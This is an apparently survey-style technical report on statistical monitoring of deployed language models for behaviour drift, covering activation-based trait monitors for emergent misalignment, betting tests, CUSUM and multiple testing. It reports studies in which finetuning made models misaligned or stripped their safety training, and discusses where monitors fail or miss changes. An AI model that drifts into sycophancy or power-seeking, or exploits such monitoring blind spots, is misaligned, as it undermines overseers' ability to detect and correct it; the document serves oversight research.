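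*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. To find the direction for a trait, the paper combines 30 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The direction is the average of the 150 activations with encouragement minus the average of the 150 with discouragement. The monitor later runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculates how far the average activation has moved in each of the seven directions. It reads the activations at the end of each prompt, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

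They tested the monitor on four open models while training them further on narrow datasets, some of them harmful, such as risky financial advice. The monitor used the seven numbers to predict how often a model would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. It missed 1.8% of the 217 saved versions that gave such answers more than 6% of the time, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the other 251.

A single internal number was less informative. Two versions of a Llama model had moved equally far along the main axis of change, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. In two of the four models, training on harmless maths problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Internal readings can therefore also detect a change in a model without showing that its behaviour has changed. Nghiem and colleagues had to calibrate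 the monitor against actual answers to interpret its readings. They tested it only during training and warn that a different architecture or training method may require recalibration.

Further training a model can also make the tools that measure it inaccurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to read a model's activations fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training the model. A correction fitted to activations from before and after training restored their performance in all nine cases tested. A provider would therefore need to recalibrate its classifiers after an update, when it most needs their readings.

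Readings taken during live conversations also depend on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. All three open models it tested moved away from that persona in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI. An increase in such conversations could therefore look like drift. Fixed prompts, like those of Nghiem and colleagues, avoid this problem.

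*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic researchers had published one such translation method in May, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). These tools are of interest partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs may reveal less about problems. The monitors are meant to catch misaligned reasoning rather than estimate how common a trait is, but a provider could track the rate of their alarms like any other behaviour score.

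### What each party can measure

| Measurement | Provider | Business customer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores on live replies | All its traffic, subject to privacy rules | Its own traffic | Only if someone shares logs |
| Scores on fixed probes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through public interfaces |
| Embeddings | Live replies and probes | Its own replies and probes | Probes only |
| Token probabilities | Yes | On some APIs | On some APIs |
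| Internal activations | Yes | Only for models it runs itself | Only for open models, or with the provider's permission |

The provider can measure the most, but a company that deploys the model may understand its own deployment better. The support company, for example, can connect a rise in flattery with a change to its help pages more easily than the provider can.

An outside auditor is in the weakest position. The auditor can run an open model's published weights as a reference, but the only reference for a closed model may be the API's own past replies, so an auditor who starts after a change may have nothing to compare with. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may not be the one the provider now serves. An auditor with fixed probes could discover such a difference, but might need the provider's help to find the cause.

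### Watching one trait or many

A company that can't predict which trait will change might want to watch as many as possible. Watching more traits makes each change harder to detect, and how much harder depends on how the monitor combines the traits.

Suppose a judge scores replies for 20 independent traits, each normally found in 5% of replies. One trait then rises to 8%. The company runs a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

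| What the monitor tests | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| Only the trait that changed | about 480 |
| Each of the 20 traits, with a stricter threshold for each | about 870 |
| The average of all 20 traits | about 8,400 |

Testing each of the 20 traits separately takes less than twice as many replies as the ideal test, although the judge has to give each reply 20 scores. Testing the single average takes more than 17 times as many replies as the ideal test, because chance variation in the other 19 traits obscures a change in one. If the company tests only one trait and picks the wrong one, it won't detect the change however many replies it uses.

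Tracking a list of 20 traits is practical, but it reveals drift only if the trait that changes is on the list. Few people would have included how often a model mentions goblins, for example. Embeddings cover far more kinds of change, but when a measure combines hundreds of numbers, noise in most of them can hide a small change in a few.

### Letting the monitor learn what to measure

One response is to look at recent replies, guess what has changed, and then test for that change. But every set of replies differs from the baseline in some way by chance, so a monitor that picks the largest difference and tests it on the same replies will raise many false alarms.

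Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by always testing a guess on the next observation. Their monitor repeats these steps:

1. It estimates from past data when a change might have happened.
2. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish the data before that point from the data after it. The classifier's output is the *witness function*, which should be high for data from after the change.
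3. It applies the witness function to the next observation and subtracts the function's average on a *calibration set*, a separate sample collected before monitoring began.
4. It treats the difference as the return on a bet that something has changed. When its accumulated winnings pass a threshold, it raises an alarm.

For example, if the next reply scores 0.9 and the calibration replies average 0.6, the return is 0.3. The monitor stakes half its money, so its money is multiplied by 1.15. A reply scoring 0.4 would multiply it by 0.9. If nothing has changed, the next reply has the same distribution as the calibration replies, so the bet has no expected profit, however the monitor picked the function. This holds exactly only if the monitor knows the function's true average before the change. With a finite calibration set, the guaranteed average run length is an approximation that improves as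 the set grows. In simulations with no change, sets of 30 replies were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target.

The researchers tried several ways of representing the data, including embeddings and answers to yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, proposed the questions and then answered them for each observation. A combined monitor averaged the evidence from these two representations. The researchers compared these monitors with fixed ones, which could not change what they measured.

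| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience rise from 52% to 88% | Proposed questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Combined |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Combined |
| Clinicians' edits to notes drafted by an AI scribe | The vendor updates the model | Combined and embeddings |

On the reviews, the monitor using proposed questions was only slightly slower than an ideal monitor that already knew the direction of the change in the embeddings. The language model soon proposed questions such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor that the researchers set up to track ambience, using a written description, was surprisingly slow. Evidently, knowing what will change is not enough if the description doesn't match how the embedding represents it. The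 advantage over fixed monitors was smaller for yellow bills, where a similar fixed monitor was in the next-fastest group, along with the adaptive monitor that used embeddings.

The scribe is the closest of the three cases to a deployed assistant. It drafted clinical notes for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and the vendor updated it in February 2026 without disclosing what had changed. Zhou and colleagues monitored the clinicians' edits from the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings did better than questions here, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. But the questions were more useful to the hospital's AI team because they showed what was different. For example, the share of "yes" answers to the question of whether the draft contained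 unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. The monitor can't establish the cause, since edits can also change when clinicians start to trust the scribe more.

The language model's work on these explanations cost a median of $13.59 for each scribe stream of at most 250 notes, or over 5 cents a note. The support company could not afford that for 10,000 replies a day, so it would have to use a sample.

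The changes in the reviews and photographs were also much larger than a rise from 5% to 8%. Thirty calibration replies are too few for such a rare trait, because there is a 21% chance that none of them would be flattering. In that case, a witness function that simply detected flattery would have a calibration average of 0. Every flattering reply would win the bet and no reply would lose it, so the monitor would raise a false alarm too early even if the assistant had not changed.

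## Guarantees against false alarms

### The same test every day

The looser of the support company's two daily tests raises an alarm when a sample of 200 replies contains 16 or more flattering ones. If the share of flattering replies stays at 5%, the test has a 4.4% chance of a false alarm each day. The chance of at least one false alarm is 74% over 30 days and 98% over 90 days.

The company could pool its data instead and test all the replies scored so far every evening. Consecutive tests would then share most of their data and usually agree, so the risk would grow more slowly, but it would still grow. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave figures for trials whose organisers test their accumulating results at the 5% level and stop once they find a difference:

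| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The chance of at least one false alarm in a year of daily tests is between 37% and 53%. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that statisticians have warned about the risk of repeated testing since the 1940s, and that one of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The warnings had little effect. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same problem in companies that watch the results of their A/B tests as they come in.

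Pocock's method for repeated testing makes each test stricter. With five tests, a threshold of 1.58% for each keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. In one lymphoma trial, tumours shrank in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on another. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4% of the time, so the result would be significant in a single test at the 5% threshold, but not in the last of five tests at 1.58%. The method requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, but a deployed assistant has no planned end date.

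Standard drift detectors can fail to limit false alarms over a whole stream. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its own window, limits them only within one window. In the experiments in *Who Drifted* (2026), a common rolling test raised false alarms on at least two thirds of unchanged streams.

### Betting against "no change"

A different kind of test, *testing by betting*, gives a guarantee for the assistant's whole service life. The adaptive monitor that Zhou and colleagues tried on restaurant reviews and clinical notes used this method, staking imaginary money on each new observation. It also works for a simple rate. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money and, before seeing each reply's score, bets that the reply is flattering, at odds that would be fair if the flattery rate were 5%. If the rate is 5% or less, the bets make no profit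 on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the rate is higher.

To test "at most 5% flattering" against a rate of 8%, the monitor updates its money after each reply:

- If the reply is flattering, it multiplies its money by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6.
- If the reply is plain, it multiplies its money by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.968.

The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 20. After 200 replies, it would have 0.25 if 10 were flattering, 5.0 if 16 were, and 22.7 if 19 were.

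At a rate of exactly 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 ≈ 1. At 3% it is about 0.987, and at 8% about 1.019. The monitor's money is therefore an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the no-change hypothesis, no matter when monitoring stops. By *Ville's inequality* (Jean Ville, 1939), the probability under that hypothesis that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, for any α between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 20, the lifetime probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

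To prove this, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as it reaches 20, or after *n* replies if it never does. None of its bets was favourable, so its expected money when it stops is at most 1. Let *P* be the probability that it reached 20. Those cases contribute at least 20*P* to the expected value, and the other cases contribute at least 0, because the monitor never goes into debt. So 20*P* ≤ 1, and *P* is at most 5%. The bound is the same for every *n*, so it holds however long the monitor runs. The true probability is a little lower, because the money usually jumps past 20.

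The time to a true alarm depends on how fast the money grows. At a true rate of 8%, its logarithm rises by an average of

0.08 × ln(0.08/0.05) + 0.92 × ln(0.92/0.95) ≈ 0.0081

per reply. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, and this takes roughly 370 replies. The number varies a lot. About half of such monitors would raise the alarm within 300 replies, and about one in ten would need 800 or more. With 200 scored replies a day, 370 replies is about two days. The looser daily test is equally fast, but it raises a false alarm about every three weeks.

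The comparison favours the betting monitor because it assumes the rate is already 8% when the monitor starts. While the rate is 5%, the monitor gradually loses its money. After 10,000 replies it would typically have about 10^−30 left, and if the rate then rose to 8%, it would need about 9,000 more replies to raise the alarm. To detect a late change quickly, a monitor needs a way to restart its bets.

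A company can also use a confidence sequence and raise the alarm when the whole interval is above 5%. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with monitors of this type that narrow the interval by combining a few human labels with many cheaper automatic ones. Their guarantee is approximate and requires enough human labels in each batch.

### Choosing the bet

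Ville's inequality covers every betting strategy that is fair under the no-change hypothesis, so a poor choice of bet slows detection but doesn't weaken the guarantee against false alarms. Ramdas and colleagues explain that for two exact rates, such as 5% and 8%, the best bet is the ratio of the data's probabilities under those rates, because it makes the logarithm of the money grow fastest on average.

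Maximizing the expected money itself would be a mistake. A bet that multiplies the money by 20 for a flattering reply and by 0 for a plain one is fair when 5% of replies are flattering. At 8%, its expected factor is 1.6, far better than 1.019. But the first plain reply would bankrupt the monitor permanently. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

The company doesn't know in advance how far the rate will rise, and a bet designed for 8% works badly for some other rates. Below about 6.4%, the monitor loses money on average, so it will probably never raise an alarm if the rate rises only to 6%. At 20%, the monitor takes about 44 replies to raise an alarm, twice as many as it would need with a bet designed for that rate.

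One solution is to split the money among several bets. The monitor could put a quarter on each of four rates, 6%, 8%, 12% and 20%, let the four amounts grow or shrink separately, and add them up. If the true rate is 8%, the quarter bet on 8% would have to grow 80-fold, from 0.25 to 20, to reach the threshold alone, which takes about 540 replies. Not knowing the rate therefore delays the alarm by at most about 170 replies.

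A monitor can also learn its bets from earlier data, but this can slow detection. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the delay with a simulated agent that walks along a line of 13 cells while an unexpected wind pushes it to the right. A monitor designed with the wind's effect known in advance would detect it after about 130 steps on average. One that learned separate bets for every cell and action took about 2,100 steps, although the wind was the same everywhere. A monitor that shared what it learned across cells took about 350. A company with several similar groups of customers would probably do better to learn one bet for all of them than one for each.

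Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for any monitor with a valid lifetime guarantee, some betting monitor has the same guarantee and never raises its alarm later than the original does. The theorem applies when the hypothesis being tested puts upper and lower limits on the probability of each outcome, as "at most 5% flattering" does.

### When replies depend on one another

The guarantee does not require the replies to be independent. Each bet only has to be fair given everything the monitor has already seen. In the example, the probability that the next reply flatters must be at most 5%, whatever the earlier scores were. Within that limit, the probability can depend on the whole history. It could be 5% in the morning and 2% in the afternoon, or drop to 1% after a complaint, and the lifetime risk of a false alarm would still be at most 5%.

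An *average* rate of 5% is not enough. Suppose that, within a conversation, the probability of flattery is 50% after a flattering reply and 2.6% after a plain one. Overall, 5% of replies are still flattering, but after each flattering reply the monitor's next bet multiplies its money by about 1.28 on average. In one very long conversation, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 would be nearly 30%.

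Scoring one random reply per conversation removes this source of error. Within a single conversation, normal behaviour may be hard to define at all. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) aimed to detect changes that it had scheduled in long dialogues, but the dialogues without a scheduled change also deteriorated from the first turn. For one metric, no threshold kept false alarms within 5% in most configurations.

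Feedback can create dependence between conversations. If the assistant remembers its customers, those who enjoyed a compliment may come back and get more compliments, so a flattering reply today makes one tomorrow more likely. Staff can cause the same problem by how they choose replies to score. If they find flattery in one queue and start taking more replies from it, the chance that the next scored reply flatters may be much higher than 5%, even though the assistant has not changed.

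A changing mix of questions breaks the condition even if the replies are independent. If a rise in personal questions alone lifts the overall rate from 5% to 8%, the monitor accumulates evidence of drift as fast as it would if the assistant's behaviour had changed.

The company can fix this by letting the bet depend on the type of question, which the monitor knows before it sees the score:

| Type of question | Rate under "no change" | Factor if flattering | Factor if plain |
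|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 15% | 1.6 | 0.894 |
| Technical | 3% | 1.6 | 0.981 |

Each row is fair at its own rate, so the guarantee holds for any mix of the two types.

The guarantee also depends on the company knowing the old rate accurately. If the assistant has always flattered in 5.5% of its replies but the company believes the figure is 5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is about 14%. The safest choice is to bet against the highest old rate consistent with the baseline data, although this makes small rises harder to detect.

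### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid the need to know the old rate by comparing the current model directly with the old one. For each prompt, their test takes these steps:

1. Both models answer the prompt. A scoring function gives each reply a behaviour score from 0 to 1. Call the old model's score *b* and the current model's score *b′*.
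2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier scores, converts each score into a number between −*q* and *q*, where *q* is less than 1/2.
3. The test multiplies its money by (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. If the money has reached 20, the test reports a change. Otherwise it trains the network again on all the scores so far and moves to the next prompt.

Suppose the scores measure toxicity and the network has learned that high scores are more common in the current model. It might convert the old model's score into 0.1 and the current model's into −0.2. The money then grows by a factor of 1.3 with no tolerance, or about 1.24 with a tolerance of 0.05.

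The tolerance refers to the distance between the two models, which Richter and colleagues define as the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*) that any permitted network could produce. If this distance is at most ε, the expected value of 1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*) is at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never greater than e^ε, the expected factor is at most 1. The money is then an e-process, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

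The proof assumes that the pairs of scores are independent and come from the same distributions throughout. It also treats each new factor as independent of the money so far, which isn't strictly true because the network learned from the same scores that determined the money. The conclusion still holds because it is enough for each factor to have an expected value of at most 1 given the past. Drawing each new prompt at random from a fixed collection ensures this, and it also prevents changes in customers' questions from affecting the comparison.

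The test needs replies from the old model, so an outside auditor of a closed model has to collect them before the change.

Comparing two models also takes more data than comparing one model with a known rate. If the old model flatters 5% of the time and the new one 8%, the best possible bet needs about 800 prompts, each answered by both models, even with the tolerance set to zero. The simple monitor needed about 370 replies from one model.

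For flattery scores of 0 and 1, the distance between two models is at most the difference between their rates, and very close to it if *q* is close to 1/2. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore accepts a rise of about one percentage point. With this tolerance, the test would probably never detect a rise from 5% to 8%, even though this rise is larger than the one it accepts. Dividing by e^ε subtracts ε from the growth of the logarithm at every prompt. The best bet gains only about 0.0037 per prompt here, so subtracting 0.01 leaves a steady loss. This example contradicts Richter and colleagues' argument that a profitable bet exists whenever the distance exceeds the tolerance. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, but for rare traits the test can miss changes several times the size of the tolerance.

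### Experiments on altered models

Richter and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of three open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B). They trained each one further on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove its safety training, and saved ten versions along the way. The test then compared each saved version with the original, using prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and an automatic toxicity score. The tolerance was 0.

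With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of cases even for the saved versions closest to the original. Versions further from the original needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds. These were large, deliberate changes to a trait the researchers already knew to measure, so the results give little evidence of how well the test would detect a small rise in flattery.

To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models with up to 4,000 prompts. Each figure comes from only 24 runs, so a rate of 4.2% means one false alarm. When they compared the altered Llama versions with themselves, nine had no false alarms and one had two in 24 runs (8%), which is well within chance.

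They also repeated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary two-sample test, after every batch of 25 prompts. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for Llama and Gemma and in none for Mistral. The betting test raised them in 4.2% of runs for Llama and in none for Gemma or Mistral. For Llama, the difference is a single run. Pocock's table is better evidence against repeated testing than this comparison.

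In a second set of experiments, Richter and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of tasks not meant to make it toxic, such as translation and writing code. Average toxicity rose. The most toxic version, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. With the tolerance set to 0.0038, the distance that a change in sampling settings produced, the test detected all five versions in every run. With larger tolerances, it detected fewer. For one version, at two settings where the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance, 3 of 24 runs still raised an alarm. If the true alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time.

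A tolerance is easier to choose when it is based on a familiar change, but the test's result then depends on how large that change is. One translation experiment used the effect of adding a few examples to the prompt. The effect was small for Llama 3 8B, and within 100 prompts the test nearly always distinguished that model from Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that translated much better. For Llama 3 70B, adding examples improved translation about as much as switching to the larger Aya model did, so the test reported no change in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

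Betting tests can also check which model is answering. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used one to audit simulated services that replaced some of a model's replies with those of another. The test detected over 99% of cases with either type of substitute, needing about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model and 68 when it was an unrelated model. When the only difference was a small change in temperature, it detected fewer than 1% of cases within 200 queries.

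### Fifty traits and four groups of customers

Suppose the company monitors 50 traits separately for four groups of customers. It then has 200 monitors, each with a lifetime false-alarm probability of up to 5%. If nothing changes, the expected number of false alarms is up to ten. If the monitors are independent and each has the full 5% risk, at least one false alarm is practically certain.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% among the monitors, which raises each threshold from 20 to 4,000. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however the monitors depend on one another. Because the money grows exponentially, a threshold 200 times as high takes less than three times as many replies to reach when a trait rises from 5% to 8%, about 1,030 instead of 370.

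Dividing the customers into groups means each group's monitor collects replies more slowly. If the company scores 200 replies a day and each group supplies 50 of them, collecting 1,030 replies from one group takes three weeks. One monitor for all customers would reach its threshold of 20 in two days if every group changed. But if only one group's rate rose to 8%, the overall rate would be 5.75%, and a bet designed for 8% would lose money and probably never raise an alarm.

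The company can also merge the evidence into a single alarm for "something has changed", raised when the average of the e-processes reaches 20. This average is itself an e-process, even if the individual e-processes depend on one another, provided that each is fair given the shared history. If one of the 200 monitors reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 4,000, the average is at least 20, so averaging never raises the alarm later than Bonferroni. It can raise the alarm earlier when several traits change together. With ten changed traits, each needs to reach only about 400, which takes roughly 740 replies. *E-values* (2019) presents simple averaging as a basis for testing many hypotheses, and Ramdas and colleagues note that it is essentially the only symmetric method that works under every kind of dependence.

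Multiplying the evidence can be much faster, but each bet has to be fair given the outcomes of the others. Scores for different traits of the same reply usually fail this requirement. Suppose "flattering" and "overfamiliar" always occur together, in 5% of replies. The product of the two factors then has an expected value of 0.05 × 1.6² + 0.95 × 0.968² ≈ 1.02, so the evidence for drift would grow on average even if the system's behaviour had not changed. Multiplying across groups of customers is safer, because each reply belongs to one group.

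*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compared these methods on 250 simulated data streams. When only a few streams had changed, Bonferroni and averaging were fastest, and the product method had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps because the unchanged streams kept lowering the product. All the methods took about 140 to 200 steps when 30% of the streams had changed, and the product method took at most about 50 when 75% had changed.

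Since nobody knows in advance how many streams will change, Bharti and colleagues propose a balanced test that gives the average and the product equal weight. It was nearly as fast as the better method in each case. They also checked a real medical image classifier for bias in ten groups of images, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. The classifier was clearly biased in eight of the ten, and the product and the balanced test detected this first. After the researchers corrected every group except colon endoscopy, Bonferroni and averaging were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

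Bonferroni can identify which trait changed, unlike a merged alarm, and so can a less strict method called e-BH. e-BH limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the traits it reports. With 200 monitors and a limit of 5%, e-BH reports one trait if its evidence reaches 4,000, two if both reach 2,000, and ten if all reach 400. This suits a company that is able to investigate a few false alarms.

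The guarantee can fail if one stream helps predict another's later scores, as Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*. Suppose the judge scores replies immediately and human reviewers score the same replies a week later. Anyone who knows the judge's scores can guess how the next bets on the reviewers' scores will turn out and stop just before a loss. To prevent this, the company can score each reply for every trait at the same time and ensure that each bet is fair given the history of all the traits.

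Ville's inequality allows a single monitor to count the most money it has ever had, even if it later loses some. A dashboard that combines several monitors' highest past amounts, however, can exceed the permitted error. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) shows that this can happen with both averaging and e-BH. In its example with two monitors, the error was about 1.08 times the limit, or 5.4% for a limit of 5%. The highest amounts can be corrected, but the monitors then need more evidence. One correction takes the square root of the highest amount and subtracts 1, so a single monitor would have to reach 441 instead of 20, which takes about 750 flattery scores instead of 370. In the paper's larger simulation, with 200 hypotheses, e-BH stayed within the limit without any correction. A company can avoid the problem without a correction by combining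 its monitors' current amounts, but a trait can then drop off the list of reported changes if its evidence falls.

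## How long a monitor takes to detect a change

### A bet that starts too early

A betting monitor that starts on the assistant's first day is slow to detect a change that comes months later, because its bet on an 8% flattery rate loses money while the rate stays at 5%. The logarithm of the money falls by about 0.007 per reply on average at 5%, and rises by only about 0.0081 per reply at 8%. After 10,000 normal replies, the monitor therefore needs about 9,000 replies at the 8% rate to raise the alarm, which takes 45 days at 200 scored replies a day. A bet that started on the day of the change would need about two days.

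The company can't know in advance when to start the bet. Change-detection procedures solve this by starting a new one before every reply.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Suppose the monitor receives 1 unit of money before each reply and stakes it on a new bet, while the older bets continue. After 10,000 normal replies it has 10,000 bets, most nearly worthless. If the rate rises at reply 10,001, the bet that starts there grows as fast as it would if monitoring had just begun.

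Two classic procedures differ in how they combine the bets. *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, tracks the largest one. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure, named after papers by Shiryaev (1963) and Roberts (1966), adds them all up. Neither has to store 10,000 amounts, because each reply multiplies every bet by the same factor. If *L*ₙ is the factor for reply *n*, the two procedures update a single number each:

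- CUSUM: *C*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*C*ₙ₋₁, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: *R*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*R*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both start at 0. CUSUM replaces its best old bet with a new one, worth 1, as soon as the old bet is worth less than that, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts keeps the old bets and adds the new one to them.

| Reply | Factor | Single bet | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain | 0.968 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
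| 2, flattering | 1.6 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 3.15 |
| 3, flattering | 1.6 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 6.64 |
| 4, plain | 0.968 | 2.40 | 2.48 | 7.40 |

The name CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", comes from doing the same calculation in logarithms. The monitor adds 0.47 for a flattering reply, subtracts 0.032 for a plain one, and resets the sum to zero whenever it goes negative.

The CUSUM statistic never falls below 0.968, no matter how many normal replies have passed, so a change in the assistant's second year takes no longer to detect than one in its first week.

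### Rare false alarms instead of none

The tradeoff for this speed is that CUSUM lacks the lifetime guarantee. Random variation has an unlimited number of new chances to push the value over the threshold, so a false alarm will eventually occur even if the assistant never changes. The company can make false alarms rare, but it can't rule them out.

The usual measure of false-alarm frequency is the *average run length*, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. Suppose the company cuts its sample to 100 scored replies a day and wants an average run length of 100,000 replies, which would take 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to collect.

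This is a weaker guarantee than a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5%, under which at least 95 of 100 unchanged assistants would never set off an alarm, whereas under CUSUM all 100 eventually would. CUSUM's run lengths are roughly exponentially distributed, so the risk of a false alarm is about the same every day. With an average of 1,000 days, the chance of a false alarm is about 31% in the first year and 84% within five years. Most companies would accept this, since a false alarm about flattery takes an afternoon of reading transcripts to check. A lifetime limit makes more sense if the alarm automatically takes the assistant out of service.

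An average run length can also hide a high risk of an early false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that raises a false alarm at the first observation with probability one half and otherwise at the seventh, for an average run length of 4. A useless monitor that tosses a coin and raises an alarm at the first reply on heads, or at reply 199,999 on tails, has an average run length of exactly 100,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds separate limits on the probability of a false alarm by any fixed time.

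### E-detectors

The traditional way to set a CUSUM threshold is to calculate or simulate how the procedure behaves on unchanged data. This requires an accurate model of that data, which is hard to get for a chatbot's replies. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) provides a threshold that works without such a model.

An *e-detector* is a non-negative quantity *M* that satisfies

E[*M*_τ] ≤ E[τ]

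for every stopping rule τ while nothing has changed. In terms of money, the monitor has received 1 unit per reply and made no favourable bets, so whenever it stops, its expected total is at most the expected number of replies so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum satisfies this, because each of its bets is an e-process. CUSUM does too, since the largest bet can't exceed the sum.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/α, and let *N* be the number of replies up to that alarm. At that moment *M* is at least 1/α, so

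1/α ≤ E[*M*_N] ≤ E[*N*]

With a threshold of 100,000, the average run length, E[*N*], is therefore at least 100,000 replies. As with the lifetime test, this holds even if the replies are not independent, as long as no bet is favourable given the data the monitor has already processed.

For Shiryaev–Roberts, the guarantee is fairly tight. If the rate is exactly 5%, the average run length equals the expected sum at the alarm. A single reply multiplies the money by at most 1.6, so both are between 100,000 and about 160,000. For CUSUM, the same threshold is far stricter than necessary and gives an average run length of about 17 million replies. A company that is sure of its old rate could lower CUSUM's threshold to about 600 and still have an average run length of 100,000. If it isn't sure, Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts, which at the same threshold always raises the alarm no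 later than CUSUM.

The researchers illustrate the difference with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that LeBron James rejoined in 2014. The target average run length was 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons. Using the points difference in each game, Shiryaev–Roberts detected an improvement on 10 March 2015. CUSUM, with the same threshold, detected it on 6 February 2016. The example shows how the methods work on real data, but it gives little evidence of how often they would succeed, because the researchers chose a team whose recovery was already famous.

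E-detectors also rule out the coin-tossing monitor. Ramdas shows that if the threshold is *b*, the probability of a false alarm within the first *t* observations is at most *t*/*b*. For the support company, this probability is at most 3% in the first 30 days. Conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies a slightly stronger version of this limit, in which the data may determine when to stop counting, is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

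Front-loading the risk of a false alarm can occasionally be useful. In one of Ramdas's examples, the measurements have normally distributed noise and the average run length is 100. A rule that accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm on the first measurement has a 39% chance of immediately detecting a shift of one standard deviation that was there from the start. With an e-detector, the chance is at most about 9%. The front-loaded rule has to be stricter after the first measurement, so its worst average delay is 11.5 measurements, compared with 10.8 for a rule with a constant threshold. A company might accept the longer delay if it starts a monitor on the day it installs a new model.

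Shin and colleagues point out that a monitor can restart bets and keep a lifetime guarantee if the starting stakes add up to no more than 1. For example, the bet that begins at reply *s* could start with 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)) units instead of 1. After 10,000 normal replies, a new bet starts with about a hundred-millionth of a unit and has to grow two-billion-fold to reach 20. When the monitored rate is 8%, this takes about 2,650 replies. That is much better than 9,000, but the delay keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of replies the assistant has given.

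### The delay formula

Once the rate has risen to 8%, the average gain in log money per reply is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new rate and the old one. For an old rate *p* and a new rate *q*, it is

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

It measures how much evidence an average reply provides that the rate is now *q* and no longer *p*. A bet that starts at the change begins with log money of 0 and has to reach the logarithm of the threshold. With the e-detector's threshold, which equals the guaranteed run length, this gives

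detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL(*q*, *p*)

For an average run length of 100,000, the numerator is 11.5.

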